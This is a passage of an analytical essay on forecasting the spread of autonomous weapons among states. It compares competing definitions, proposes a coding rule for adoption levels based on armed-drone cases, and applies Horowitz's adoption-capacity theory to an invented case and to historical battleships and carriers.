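# Predicting Which States Will Field Autonomous Weapons, How Fast and Why

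## What is being predicted and what counts as a case

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and by the 1990s Israel was exporting a small aircraft that searches for radars and dives into them. Cheaper sensors and processors have since increased the range of targets these weapons can attack and the number of states that could build or buy them.

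Forecasting the spread of autonomous weapons means asking which states will have them in service with trained units, how fast each will get there, and why some will move early while others, sometimes richer ones, wait. The reasons matter as much as the names and dates, because forecasters need them to revise a forecast sensibly when a new supplier halves the price or a war changes many governments' views.

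The people who need these forecasts mostly buy weapons, license their export or negotiate rules on them. An air-defence battery stays in service for decades, so a defence ministry that orders one today has to estimate what its neighbours will fly in the 2040s. An official who licenses arms exports has to judge whether a refusal will hold a buyer back for ten years or send it to a competitor. Diplomats in Geneva, who discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, want to know which states will already have units to disband if new rules ever take effect. Seventy-six states back the current draft as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). However, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*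 (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference closed in November without a mandate to negotiate.

### Devices and ways of fighting

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice from its first users to others. Technologies and practices spread at different speeds. A state can simply import a device, but a major military innovation is a significant change in how leading militaries organise and fight. To adopt one, a state has to retrain officers, break up old units, form new ones and usually end some careers. In May 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, several of them better armoured. Germany had massed its tanks in divisions with radios, motorised infantry and air support, while France had scattered many of its own among the infantry, a difference that a count of tank owners would miss.

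The United States is planning an organisational change of this sort. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A combatant command is a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services, so the proposal concerns who trains, commands and employs the weapons. Two months later officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

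Most of what states have done with autonomous weapons so far is closer to buying a device than to reorganizing an army. A destroyer with an automatic anti-missile gun, for example, has much the same crew and tactics as one without. The event worth predicting therefore falls between the two. It is usually called fielding, which means having a weapon in service with trained units able to use it.

### Three weapons under one word

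News reports use "drone" for at least three things that a forecaster has to keep apart.

The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is a remotely piloted aircraft. It is an armed MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone, a type that carries weapons, flies for many hours and returns to a runway. A crew on the ground watches the camera feed, and a person decides when to release each bomb. The aircraft can hold a course by itself, but it does not choose its targets.

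The American Switchblade 300 and the Israeli Harpy are both loitering munitions, weapons that circle an area and then destroy themselves in striking a target. A soldier fires the Switchblade from a tube, watches its video, picks a target and can call off the dive. The Harpy's crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. Its seeker compares radar signals with a stored library, and when it finds a match, the Harpy dives without anyone watching or confirming the target.

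The Harpy is both a loitering munition and an autonomous weapon. "Loitering" describes what happens to the airframe and "autonomous" describes who or what picks the target, so knowing one tells you little about the other. The most useful public inventory, Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), leaves out one-way attack drones like the Harpy. It is a good record of which states have aircraft like the TB2, but it is not a list of which states have autonomous weapons.

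### Three definitions

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon agree that, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human input, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives as the predominant view. Borderline cases are harder to classify, and they include most of the weapons already in service. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons has exposed how little agreement there is on the term, even inside one government.

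**The US Directive.** The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The original 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when it came out, defined an autonomous weapon as one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The January 2023 version keeps that test, and under both versions a weapon still counts if a supervisor can override it. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons and guided munitions capable of automated target selection, as shown in the text annotated by Paul Scharre for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already chosen.

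The Directive's wording may change. In June, Democratic US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about a presidential memorandum of 5 June that ordered an update (Gallego 2026). According to Gallego's office, the Pentagon had 90 days to make the update, with instructions to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That period ended in early September. Datasets based on the Directive should record which version the coders used. This section compares the 2023 version with its alternatives.

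Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has described an autonomous weapon by what triggers it. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", so the user does not choose the particular target or know exactly when or where this will happen. The ICRC has accepted that this broad description includes mines, as rudimentary cases.

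How broadly autonomous weapons are defined is separate from how broadly they are prohibited, though people often confuse the two. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to keep the prohibitions already in the expert group's draft, in particular the one on using systems whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A warship will still be a military object when the weapon arrives, whereas a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk hitting civilians,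 the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

The newest definition is in paragraph 25 of a report that the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted on 4 September 2026. It applies the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" to at least one weapon and its supporting technology, "operating together", if they can identify, select and engage a target so that loss of life results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari sets out and criticises the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

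Delegates argued over nearly every word of this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination. That draft also restored the verb "identify" and replaced "death" with "loss of life", changes recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The final version dropped "functionally integrated". Shortly before adoption, the chair read out a statement of how the group understood the paragraph, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. Two points in the statement directly affect counting.

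- Capability decides. The group considered proposals based on the purpose for which engineers designed a system, or on its main function, and did not adopt them.
- A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific group of targets, for instance one particular formation. If they have only given it a class of targets, and the system works out which objects belong to the class, it falls inside.

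The paragraph binds nobody. Turkey, in the same session, put on record its understanding that the characterisation is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

### Which existing weapons each definition includes

The Phalanx is an American ship gun from 1980. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile by radar, assesses whether the missile is a threat, tracks it and fires, because a sailor would be too slow. Under the Directive it is a supervised autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon exempts supervised defences of ships and bases from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The Phalanx also fits the ICRC's description, though the ICRC's proposed additions would not affect it because its usual target is a missile.

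Paragraph 25 is harder to apply to the Phalanx, because a gun that shoots down missiles does not normally kill anyone. But the chair reads "is capable of" as also applying to the manner of engagement, and later versions of the Phalanx can fire at aircraft and small boats, which carry people. So the Phalanx probably counts. Air defences can kill people, as they did in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot batteries working under largely automatic procedures shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

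Similar radar-hunting weapons can be classified differently. The Harpy counts as autonomous under all three definitions because its crew supplies a class of targets and an area, and the weapon then selects and attacks a target. The American HARM missile, in service since the 1980s, homes on the same kind of signal. But when a pilot has detected a particular radar and fires a HARM at it, a human has chosen the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous at most. The two weapons differ because the HARM flies for minutes while the Harpy can wait for hours, so the Harpy's crew need not know of any particular radar at launch.

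| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC description | CCW paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun, automatic mode | Autonomous, supervised | Autonomous | Probably autonomous, on the chair's reading |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| HARM fired at a radar the pilot has detected | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Mines | Outside the Directive | Rudimentary autonomous weapon | Doubtful: a simple mine identifies nothing |
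| Switchblade 300 | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

These entries apply the definitions to how each weapon normally works. No official body has issued such a list, and a lawyer could contest several entries.

By the mid-2010s, at least thirty states already had ship, base or vehicle defences with an automatic mode. Under any of the broad definitions, then, much of the diffusion has already happened, and a prediction that a medium-sized navy will field an autonomous weapon by 2030 describes something that has already occurred. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that air-defence weapons are often autonomous without being offensive, and sorts autonomous weapons into three product classes by sophistication. Supervised defences against missiles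 and aircraft are best counted separately, because the open forecasting question is which states will field autonomous weapons that go out and search for targets.

### Why counting is hard

Analysts can count tanks and aircraft carriers, though the work is tedious, because satellites photograph them and navies publish the names of their ships. Autonomy often leaves no such trace because it can be a software setting. An update may allow a munition that once waited for an operator's approval to attack without it, with no change to the hardware, so analysts can learn very little about its autonomy from a photograph of it on its launcher.

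Outsiders could follow the arming of Dutch Reaper drones. Crews began training on the unarmed aircraft in April 2022. The government approved arming them in May 2023, after a vote in parliament, and in August 2026 the defence ministry confirmed that the aircraft were flying with weapons. Drone Wars UK could log each step because spending, votes and missiles under wings are all visible. A state can decide to let a munition choose its own targets without producing any of these signs.

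Whether the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that explodes on its target, counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how it is set. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used such weapons, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to select the target. A researcher deciding whether to count Libya as a case has to choose which account to believe, because the wreckage is unlikely to show how the software was set on a particular day in 2020.

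Governments also distort the record, sometimes by concealment and sometimes by exaggeration. Palestinians reported Israeli drone strikes from 2004, but Israel's military censor lifted the gag order on the subject only in July 2022. A dataset that relied on official statements would have dated Israeli combat use eighteen years late. In March 2022, Russia's defence ministry released what it described as footage of Orion drone strikes in Ukraine, but Drone Wars UK judged that the videos were spliced together from different material. Bangladesh displayed a replica TB2 at a national parade a year before its army inducted the first real ones.

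The temptation to mislead is probably stronger with autonomy. A government facing humanitarian criticism benefits from insisting that humans are in control, while an arms maker can attract customers by advertising that its weapons are autonomous. The Pentagon says "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be true, but the Directive it cites allows for weapons that select targets without an operator, and nobody outside the chain of command can check how crews set them in a given operation.

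It is also hard to decide what to count. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that "operating together" is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts. In a networked system, one sensor might spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classify it, and the nearest launcher fire. The parts that make up the autonomous weapon can change from one attack to the next, and it may not be possible to list them in advance. A state might own all the parts for years but acquire an autonomous weapon only when an engineer connects them. For such networks, the better unit of observation is the function (whether the state's forces let machines select the targets) rather than the item of equipment.

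### A coding rule with four levels

A forecast needs a rule for classifying states that two people could apply separately and get the same answer. Four levels are enough: tested, owned, fielded and used in combat. Armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones make a good training set because there is far more public information about them than about autonomous weapons, and the entries in Drone Wars UK include a clear example of each level.

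| Level | Evidence required | Example from armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | A working prototype in trials, with none in service | Taiwan's home-built Teng Yun, which suffered a crash in February 2021 and another that came to light in February 2023 |
| Owned | Delivery to the armed forces, without good evidence of units able to use it | Turkmenistan, which paraded three TB2s in 2021 and again in 2022, possibly for prestige |
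| Fielded | Trained crews, a base or unit, and repeated flights or exercises | Qatar, whose pilots trained for four months and whose TB2s appear only in videos of exercises |
| Used in combat | An attack on an enemy by the state's own forces | Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed two rebel commanders with a drone strike in January 2024 |

For autonomous weapons, the rule works only if the level refers to the autonomous mode. If an army uses a loitering munition in battle with a soldier choosing every target, that counts as combat use of the munition but is not evidence of autonomy.

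The crews must also be the state's own. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and had them in action that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have flown them. The force that controls eastern Libya has drones at an airbase near Benghazi but no known ability to operate them. In Somalia one minister announced that Turkish drones were fighting al-Shabaab, another denied it, and Turkey told UN investigators that the aircraft were its own. Coding all these drones as fielded by the country where they are located would inflate the count and, worse, make adoption look easier than it is.

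Each level needs its own date, because the gaps between them help show how hard a weapon is to absorb. Ukraine received its first TB2s in spring 2019, declared them operational two years later, in April 2021, and made its first strike that October. France had flown unarmed Reapers since 2014 and carried out its first Reaper strike two days after completing a test launch in December 2019. The French crews were new to the missile but already knew the aircraft, the base and the routines. Autonomy might also be put to use quickly where it arrives as an update to a weapon that troops already know.

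Finally, states must be able to move down. Most published counts never move a state down, so they miss cases like Iraq. Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4 drones at the start of 2015 and released video of a first strike on Islamic State that December, which puts it at the top level within a year. By 2019, according to a US military report that Drone Wars UK cites, crashes and maintenance trouble had left one CH-4 in working order. One aircraft can't sustain regular operations, so a strict coder would return Iraq to "owned" for that year. Photographs from January 2026 show the newer CH-5 at an Iraqi airbase. They establish ownership again, but not whether Iraq has solved the maintenance problem.

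Jordan bought six CH-4Bs in 2016, disliked how they performed and put them up for sale. According to some reports they went to a militia in Libya, and according to later ones they were still for sale. The latest indications are that Jordan has withdrawn them from service. The inventory nonetheless lists both Jordan and Iraq as states operating armed MALE drones. The compilers explain their doubts in notes, but a researcher who copies only the country names into a spreadsheet loses those notes. An estimate of how many states could send armed drones into battle next month should exclude Jordan, and for several years Iraq hardly belonged in the total either.

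By the definition in Directive 3000.09, South Korea has fielded autonomous weapons for decades. Its warships carry automatic guns that defend against missiles, and it bought Harpys from Israel around the turn of the century. It is not known to have used these weapons in combat, so it ranks one level below the top.

A different definition covers only the anti-personnel class that the ICRC wants banned, which is autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It excludes the ship guns and the Harpys, leaving only the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea and that the army tried out there in 2010. Some reports said the gun had an automatic firing mode. A company spokesman said it could detect intruders but could not fire on them by itself. South Korea is therefore at "tested" if the reports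 are right and has no level at all if the company is.

Both codings describe the same South Korean arsenal, but the question "Will South Korea field an autonomous weapon by 2030?" was settled a generation ago under one and remains wide open under the other. A forecaster who never wrote down the definition could therefore claim to have been right either way.

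## Adoption-capacity theory and how to measure what an innovation demands

Coding a state as "owned" or "fielded" records how far it has got. To predict which states will move up a level, a forecaster also needs to understand what holds the others back. The usual starting point is adoption-capacity theory, from Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and a military that can absorb the resulting changes in recruiting, training and operations.

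Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs to acquire. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its training, careers, units and doctrine. It appears on both sides of the comparison because each innovation requires a certain amount of it and each military has a certain amount.

The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it should spread and the less likely any one state is to try it. A state that does try should succeed if it has at least as much of both as the innovation requires. These predictions concern major military innovations. Adoption of a device that fits into existing units depends mostly on its price.

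The theory covers only a state's capacity to adopt an innovation. It does not explain why a state would want one, and Horowitz treats threats, geography and domestic politics as separate inputs, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* (2018). A rich and adaptable state with no enemies could have a high capacity to adopt an innovation and still never do so.

Scores also need a date, and the natural one is just before the demonstration point, the first public use that convinces other states an innovation works. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima. Some militaries will change in response, so scores based on measurements taken long afterwards will reflect the innovation's effects as well as the capacity to adopt it.

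### Step one: what the innovation costs

Financial intensity depends mainly on the price of each unit of hardware, and civilian uses lower that price. Carmakers and phone companies have already paid for much of the research behind a commercial component, and its manufacturers will sell it to almost anyone. For a purely military technology such as stealth, each state has to pay for the development itself or find an ally willing to share. Horowitz (2018) later applied the same distinction to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. A military can also afford to experiment with cheap hardware.

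Unit price can mislead because one unit is rarely useful on its own. A better figure is the price multiplied by the smallest quantity that makes a working force, divided by the buyer's annual spending on equipment. Even then, the score is coarse. The Yale Review of International Studies compares a Swedish Gotland-class submarine, at about $100 million, with an American F-18 fighter, at about $85 million. It rates both as medium in cost and in organisational demands, yet most states have fighters and far fewer have submarines. The comparison is a little unfair, since landlocked states have no use for submarines, but it shows that a label like "medium" can hide large differences.

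Costs change too, so a cost score from ten years ago may be badly out of date. Nuclear weapons became cheaper to acquire as information spread and more scientists gained experience with them, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state can also spread the cost of a nuclear programme over many years, which makes a large total easier to bear.

What a state can afford depends partly on what its government chooses to spend. States typically spend between 1% and 10% of national income on their militaries, according to the Yale Review of International Studies, so a government that feels threatened might find several times as much money as one that feels safe and has the same economy. It makes sense to score affordability twice, once at current spending and once at the highest share of national income the state has sustained in recent decades.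 If the two scores lead to different forecasts, the forecaster should say that the outcome depends on how threatened the government feels.

### Step two: how much has to change

An innovation's price is a poor guide to how much an organization must change to adopt it. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) cites an estimate that the parts for a suicide bomb cost about $150, yet most terrorist groups have never adopted the tactic.

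Horowitz scores the organisational change an innovation requires by looking at the first mover, the organisation that first made it work. If that organisation was unusually flexible, he infers that the innovation requires a lot of organisational capital. This method uses evidence about something that actually happened, but it relies on a single organisation, some of whose traits may have had nothing to do with its success. It also gives no score until somebody has succeeded, so it cannot help to predict who will go first. And it probably exaggerates the difficulty for everyone else, because a first mover has to invent methods that followers can copy or learn from a friendly instructor.

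A forecaster can supplement it with a list of the changes the military would have to make. Horowitz, in *The diffusion of military power*, the 2006 dissertation on which the book is based, names recruitment, training and warfighting doctrine. In practice it is more useful to ask which units the military would have to disband, which officers would lose the command they have spent twenty years working towards, and who would gain the authority to order an attack. Counting the changes treats them all as equal, though adding a training course is easier than abolishing a branch of the army.

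An innovation is disruptive when it requires an organization to work differently, not just when it is difficult. Horowitz draws on business research, which finds that large firms are good at improving their existing products but do badly when a new product requires different routines. Their expertise becomes an obstacle because the people who have it also have the most influence. By the same logic, a faster fighter may be very hard to fly and still suit an air force well, because it favors the pilots who already lead the service.

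### Step three: how well each military can change

Horowitz scores a military's organisational capital with three indicators: experimentation, organisational age and critical task focus.

**Experimentation** is the military's willingness to try out disruptive ideas, and the book measures it with budget data. The share of the budget spent on research is a better measure than the total amount, because the total would give rich states a high score for organisational capital simply for being rich. The main difficulty is that research budgets usually also include improvements to existing weapons, which shouldn't count as experimentation. Spending also doesn't show whether the military acted on the results. Britain, for example, ran pioneering trials of a mechanised force in the late 1920s and then disbanded it.

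**Organisational age** is the time since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. Older militaries score lower, following reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. As an organisation ages, it accumulates layers of approval and people whose standing depends on current practice, and both can block change. A revolution or a lost war clears many of them out.

The dates used to calculate a military's organisational age are easy to look up, but deciding which ones count is harder. If the last major war the United States lost was Vietnam, which ended in 1975, its military had an organisational age of 51 in 2026. If Afghanistan counts, the age was 5, even though the Pentagon has the same committees under either coding.

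A more basic doubt, raised in the Yale Review of International Studies, is that an old organisation may have survived because it is good at adapting. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that size might be a better measure than age (Gilli and Gilli, *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, 2015). They point out that Clayton Christensen's work on disruptive innovation, from which Horowitz takes much of his vocabulary, is about large firms. Christensen also describes old firms that coped and young ones that failed. Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider body of management research and that size is the wrong test. The Gillis' own results suggest that size is not an easy replacement for age. Among terrorist groups, size sometimes had no effect on adoption and sometimes went with more adoption, when they had taken the theory to predict less. For now it seems best to calculate both measures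 and see whether the ranking of states changes.

**Critical task focus** is how narrowly a military defines its main job. Organisations have trouble changing when they confuse a goal with one method of reaching it. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, which emphasised overwhelming firepower. This emphasis led it to measure success by body count and made counterinsurgency harder to adopt. The US Marine Corps, by contrast, defines its objectives broadly.

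The book codes this indicator from internal documents. This requires access, which many militaries refuse, and judgement, since "narrow" has no unit of measurement. Manuals may also describe the military a general wants rather than the one that exists. At a minimum, two people should score the documents separately and report how often they agreed.

These indicators overlap. Horowitz observes that young terrorist groups tend not to have settled on a method, so they score well on both age and task focus. If the same holds for armies, adding up the scores counts youth twice. The Yale Review of International Studies points out that none of the indicators measures how well educated a military's people are, which presumably matters when the innovation runs on software.

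### The four combinations

Combining the scores for money and organisational change gives four kinds of innovation. The table's entries for speed, first-mover advantage and effect on power follow Lin-Greenberg's 2024 MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*. The likely adopters follow from Horowitz's argument about who can meet each kind of demand.

| Money required | Organisational change required | Speed | Likely adopters | First-mover advantage | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
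|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Almost any state that wants it | Short | Small or short-lived | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Rich states, and poorer ones willing to sacrifice a great deal | Relatively short | Tends to reinforce existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Flexible militaries, often smaller or younger | Relatively long | Can threaten existing powers | Blitzkrieg |
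| High | High | Slow | A few states with both money and flexibility | Relatively long | Large and lasting | Carrier warfare |

First-mover advantage is the lead a state holds between adopting an innovation and its rivals catching up. In this table, it depends more on organisational change than on money. A rich rival can order the technology soon after a demonstration, but it may not be able to reorganise around it until a generation of officers retires. The longer the first mover has the innovation to itself, the more relative power it should gain. Late adopters then regain some of that power because they face lower barriers than the pioneers did.

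Two of the combinations have the same predicted speed of adoption but favor different states. When an innovation is expensive but easy to absorb, wealth determines who adopts it, and strong states stay strong. When it is cheap but disruptive, the leading military may be the one least able to adopt it. A forecaster who predicts only how many states will have a weapon by some date would miss this difference.

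Innovations don't always fit into a corner of the table. The book treats the battleship, for instance, as medium on both scales. "Fast" and "slow" are relative terms that don't correspond to a set number of years, so the scores produce a ranking, and dates have to come from another source.

### What states do instead of adopting

A state that cannot or will not adopt an innovation may still have neighbours that do. Horowitz describes three other options for such a state: counter the innovation, find allies or move towards neutrality.

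Countering an innovation means making it less useful to whoever has it. Most states that worry about aircraft carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than carriers of their own. A counter has its own financial and organisational demands, so a forecaster should score it separately. A counter that is cheaper and less disruptive than the original will probably spread faster, and it may end the first mover's lead before anyone has copied the innovation.

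A state can ally with the innovator, or with others against the innovator, and rely on its allies' capabilities. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose American protection instead. Horowitz argues that an alliance takes away some of a state's freedom of action, but becomes more attractive as the hardware gets more expensive and has fewer commercial uses. Alliances can also speed up adoption, because an ally may hand over the technology and the knowledge of how to use it, so a protected state may still become an adopter.

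Neutrality means staying out of the conflicts in which the innovation would matter. It costs little, but it only works if the neighbours cooperate.

These options make non-adoption hard to interpret. A state with no carriers may have tried and failed, or it may have decided that missiles were a better use of the money. The Yale Review of International Studies identifies a related gap in the theory, which holds that an innovation's demands determine whether states attempt it and a state's capacity determines whether it succeeds, as if governments could not foresee their own limits. The theory could instead assume that governments compare the demands with their capacity before they start. Most states that would fail would then never try, and the failures on record would come mainly from governments that misjudged their capacity.

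### An invented case

Suppose a country called Ruvia breaks up its artillery regiments and replaces them with 600 ordinary delivery vans, each carrying two soldiers and four guided rockets. Any infantry sergeant can mark a target on a shared digital map, and the nearest van fires at it without asking headquarters for permission. Ruvia uses this system to win a border war. Footage spreads around the world within a day, which makes the war the demonstration point.

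Financial intensity is low. Each van costs $400,000 with its launcher, radio and rockets, so the whole force costs $240 million, or $60 million a year over four years. The vans and radios are commercial products, and only the rockets have to come from an arms maker.

The organisational demands are high. Sergeants have to learn to call in fire that colonels used to approve, and the army has to rewrite its rules on who may order a strike. The regiments disappear, and so do the commands that artillery officers hoped to hold. Because the innovation is cheap but disruptive, the theory predicts that it will spread at medium speed and give Ruvia a relatively long lead, and that armies proud of their artillery will find it hardest to copy.

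Ruvia has three neighbours, which a forecaster scores as they stood on the eve of the war.

| | Belmark | Corvia | Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual equipment budget | $10 billion | $300 million | $40 million |
| Yearly cost of a van force, as a share of it | 0.6% | 20% | 150% |
| Share of defence budget spent on experiments | 0.5%, mostly on better guns | 4% | 3% |
| Years since regime change or lost major war | 90 | 8 | 12 |
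| Artillery's task in the army manual | Deliver massed fire by regiments | Stop an invader before the capital | Hold the mountain passes |
| Forecast | Buys vans early, changes late | Adopts first | Seeks an alternative |

Belmark can easily afford the vans, but its manual defines the artillery's job as the task that the innovation eliminates. Belmark will therefore most likely buy the vans and assign them to existing regiments, keeping the colonels' approval without adopting the new way of fighting. Corvia has to give up a fifth of its equipment budget for four years, a painful sacrifice, but its army is too new to have many colonels who would lose from the change.

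Tarn could probably make the change but cannot afford it. It might accept Ruvian protection in return for a base, or stay neutral if Ruvia does not intend to take it over. It might also buy jammers that cut the vans off from the shared map. Jammers are cheap and threaten nobody's career, so by the theory's logic they should spread faster than the vans.

Working through the numbers also shows which facts would change the forecast. Halving the price would still leave Tarn spending 75% of its budget on vans. But if 100 vans were enough to be useful, the force would cost $10 million a year at today's price, or 25% of the budget, and Tarn would become a plausible adopter. Price hardly matters for Belmark, but a lost war would reset its organisational age to zero, and a forecaster should then move it up the list.

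If Belmark abolishes its regiments within three years while Corvia's officers refuse to give up their guns, the forecast will have failed because the scores were wrong about which armies could change.

### Measuring capacity before the outcome is known

In the invented case the scores come before the result, whereas a researcher scoring historical cases already knows who succeeded. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies argues that organisational capital is so loosely defined that the reasoning can become circular: a state adopted because it had the capacity, and we know it had the capacity because it adopted. Used this way, the theory would fit any outcome and so could not predict which states will adopt.

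Horowitz anticipated the problem in his work on terrorist groups, where he wrote that researchers need a measure of capacity from just before the innovation appears, "to avoid a tautology". The indicators can in principle meet this requirement, since budgets, manuals and the dates of lost wars are all on record before anyone knows who will adopt the innovation.

Armoured warfare offers a quick test of whether organisational age predicts adoption. In 1930 the German army had an organisational age of 12, because Germany lost a major war and changed its regime in 1918. The French army's age was about 60, because France had last done both in 1870–71. A coder working in 1930 could have found these dates in an encyclopaedia and correctly predicted that Germany would reorganise around tanks more readily than France. The same coder would have given Italy an age of 8, since Mussolini took power in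 1922, and expected its army to do at least as well as Germany's, but it did far worse, partly because Italy lacked industry.

The Italian result is evidence against age as an indicator, at least when used alone. But it is also evidence against the charge of circularity, because a score inferred from the outcome would have matched what happened in Italy.

Hindsight can more easily bias how a coder reads budgets and manuals. A coder who knows that France fell in 1940 will find rigidity in French manuals of the 1930s, but might have found discipline in the same pages if France had won. Coders who don't know the outcome would help, but almost all military historians know this one.

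Even a measure taken from before the outcome may capture the wrong thing. Gilli and Gilli show this with Horowitz's data on 233 terrorist groups, which counts a group's age from its founding to 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year gets an age of 23. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may have adopted it because young groups are flexible, or the attacks and the wars that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start. Founding dates cannot separate these explanations. Horowitz answered that what matters is whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared, but that comparison still does not separate flexibility from exposure to other groups' attacks.

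The same problem arises with states. Defeat removes officers who would have resisted change and gives a country a strong reason to try something new. Germany in 1930 had both the looser organisation and the grievance, so its success with tanks doesn't show which mattered more.

Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz's test assumes every group had the same interest in suicide bombing. The test therefore counts groups that never wanted to adopt it as groups that couldn't, which makes the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. For states, the remedy is to record attempts separately from successful adoption, using orders, trial units and budget lines, and to compare successes with failures among the states that tried. This is still imperfect if the least capable states never tried because they expected to fail.

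Researchers can measure organisational capital in advance, but when they score past cases they can rarely prove that hindsight didn't influence them. Forecasting is a better test, because scores for fifty militaries published today, along with the coding rules, cannot be based on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

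## Checking the theory against battle fleets, carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

Forecasts of that kind take decades to check, so for now the evidence for adoption-capacity theory is historical. Horowitz's book tests the theory on battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, which differ widely in what they require. Suicide bombing requires little money but a great deal of organisational change, according to the Yale Review of International Studies.

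Horowitz's methods vary with the number of adopters. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview about the book, he said he used regression where there were enough cases to show a pattern. For carriers he relied on case studies and simple counts, because very few countries learned to project power with them.

### Battle fleets

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four. It made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Germany had a ship of the same type in service by October 1909, Brazil and the United States by January 1910, and Japan by 1912. When war broke out in August 1914, nine navies had such ships.

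The new fleets changed what sailors had to know. *Power and Arms* (Larsen 2018) describes how gunnery officers studied advanced mathematics instead of learning to climb the rigging, and how crews learned to take engines apart. But officers who had spent their careers preparing for gun battles between large ships could still expect to fight them. Submarines threatened that expectation. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the Dreadnought through, also wanted to defend Britain's home waters with submarines and torpedo craft instead of battleships. Larsen argues that he failed partly because this plan required the navy to change much more than the new fleets had.

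This comparison is useful because both innovations reached the same navy in the same period. The Royal Navy embraced the expensive one, which suited its officers, but resisted centring its strategy on the submarine, which was cheaper and more disruptive. It still acquired submarines, and by 1914 Britain had more of them than any other country.

In 1910 Brazil owned dreadnoughts but had hardly fielded them. It bought them from British yards and had one in service before Japan, France, Italy or Russia did. That November the crews mutinied over flogging and aimed their guns at Rio de Janeiro, and the navy later removed parts of the guns so that nobody could fire them. The coding rule for armed drones would still count Brazil as an owner that year.

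The theory predicts that a medium-medium innovation will spread at an intermediate speed. Nine navies in under eight years fits that prediction, but so would many other figures. The evidence for the prediction about late adopters is stronger. Britain was the only country with the new type of ship for less than three years, and according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz argues that the break with older ships helped Germany catch up because Germany had no large old fleet to replace.

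### Aircraft carriers

Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to help them, with aircraft that would find the enemy fleet and report where shells were falling. Horowitz argues that the American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose aircraft attacked independently of battleships.

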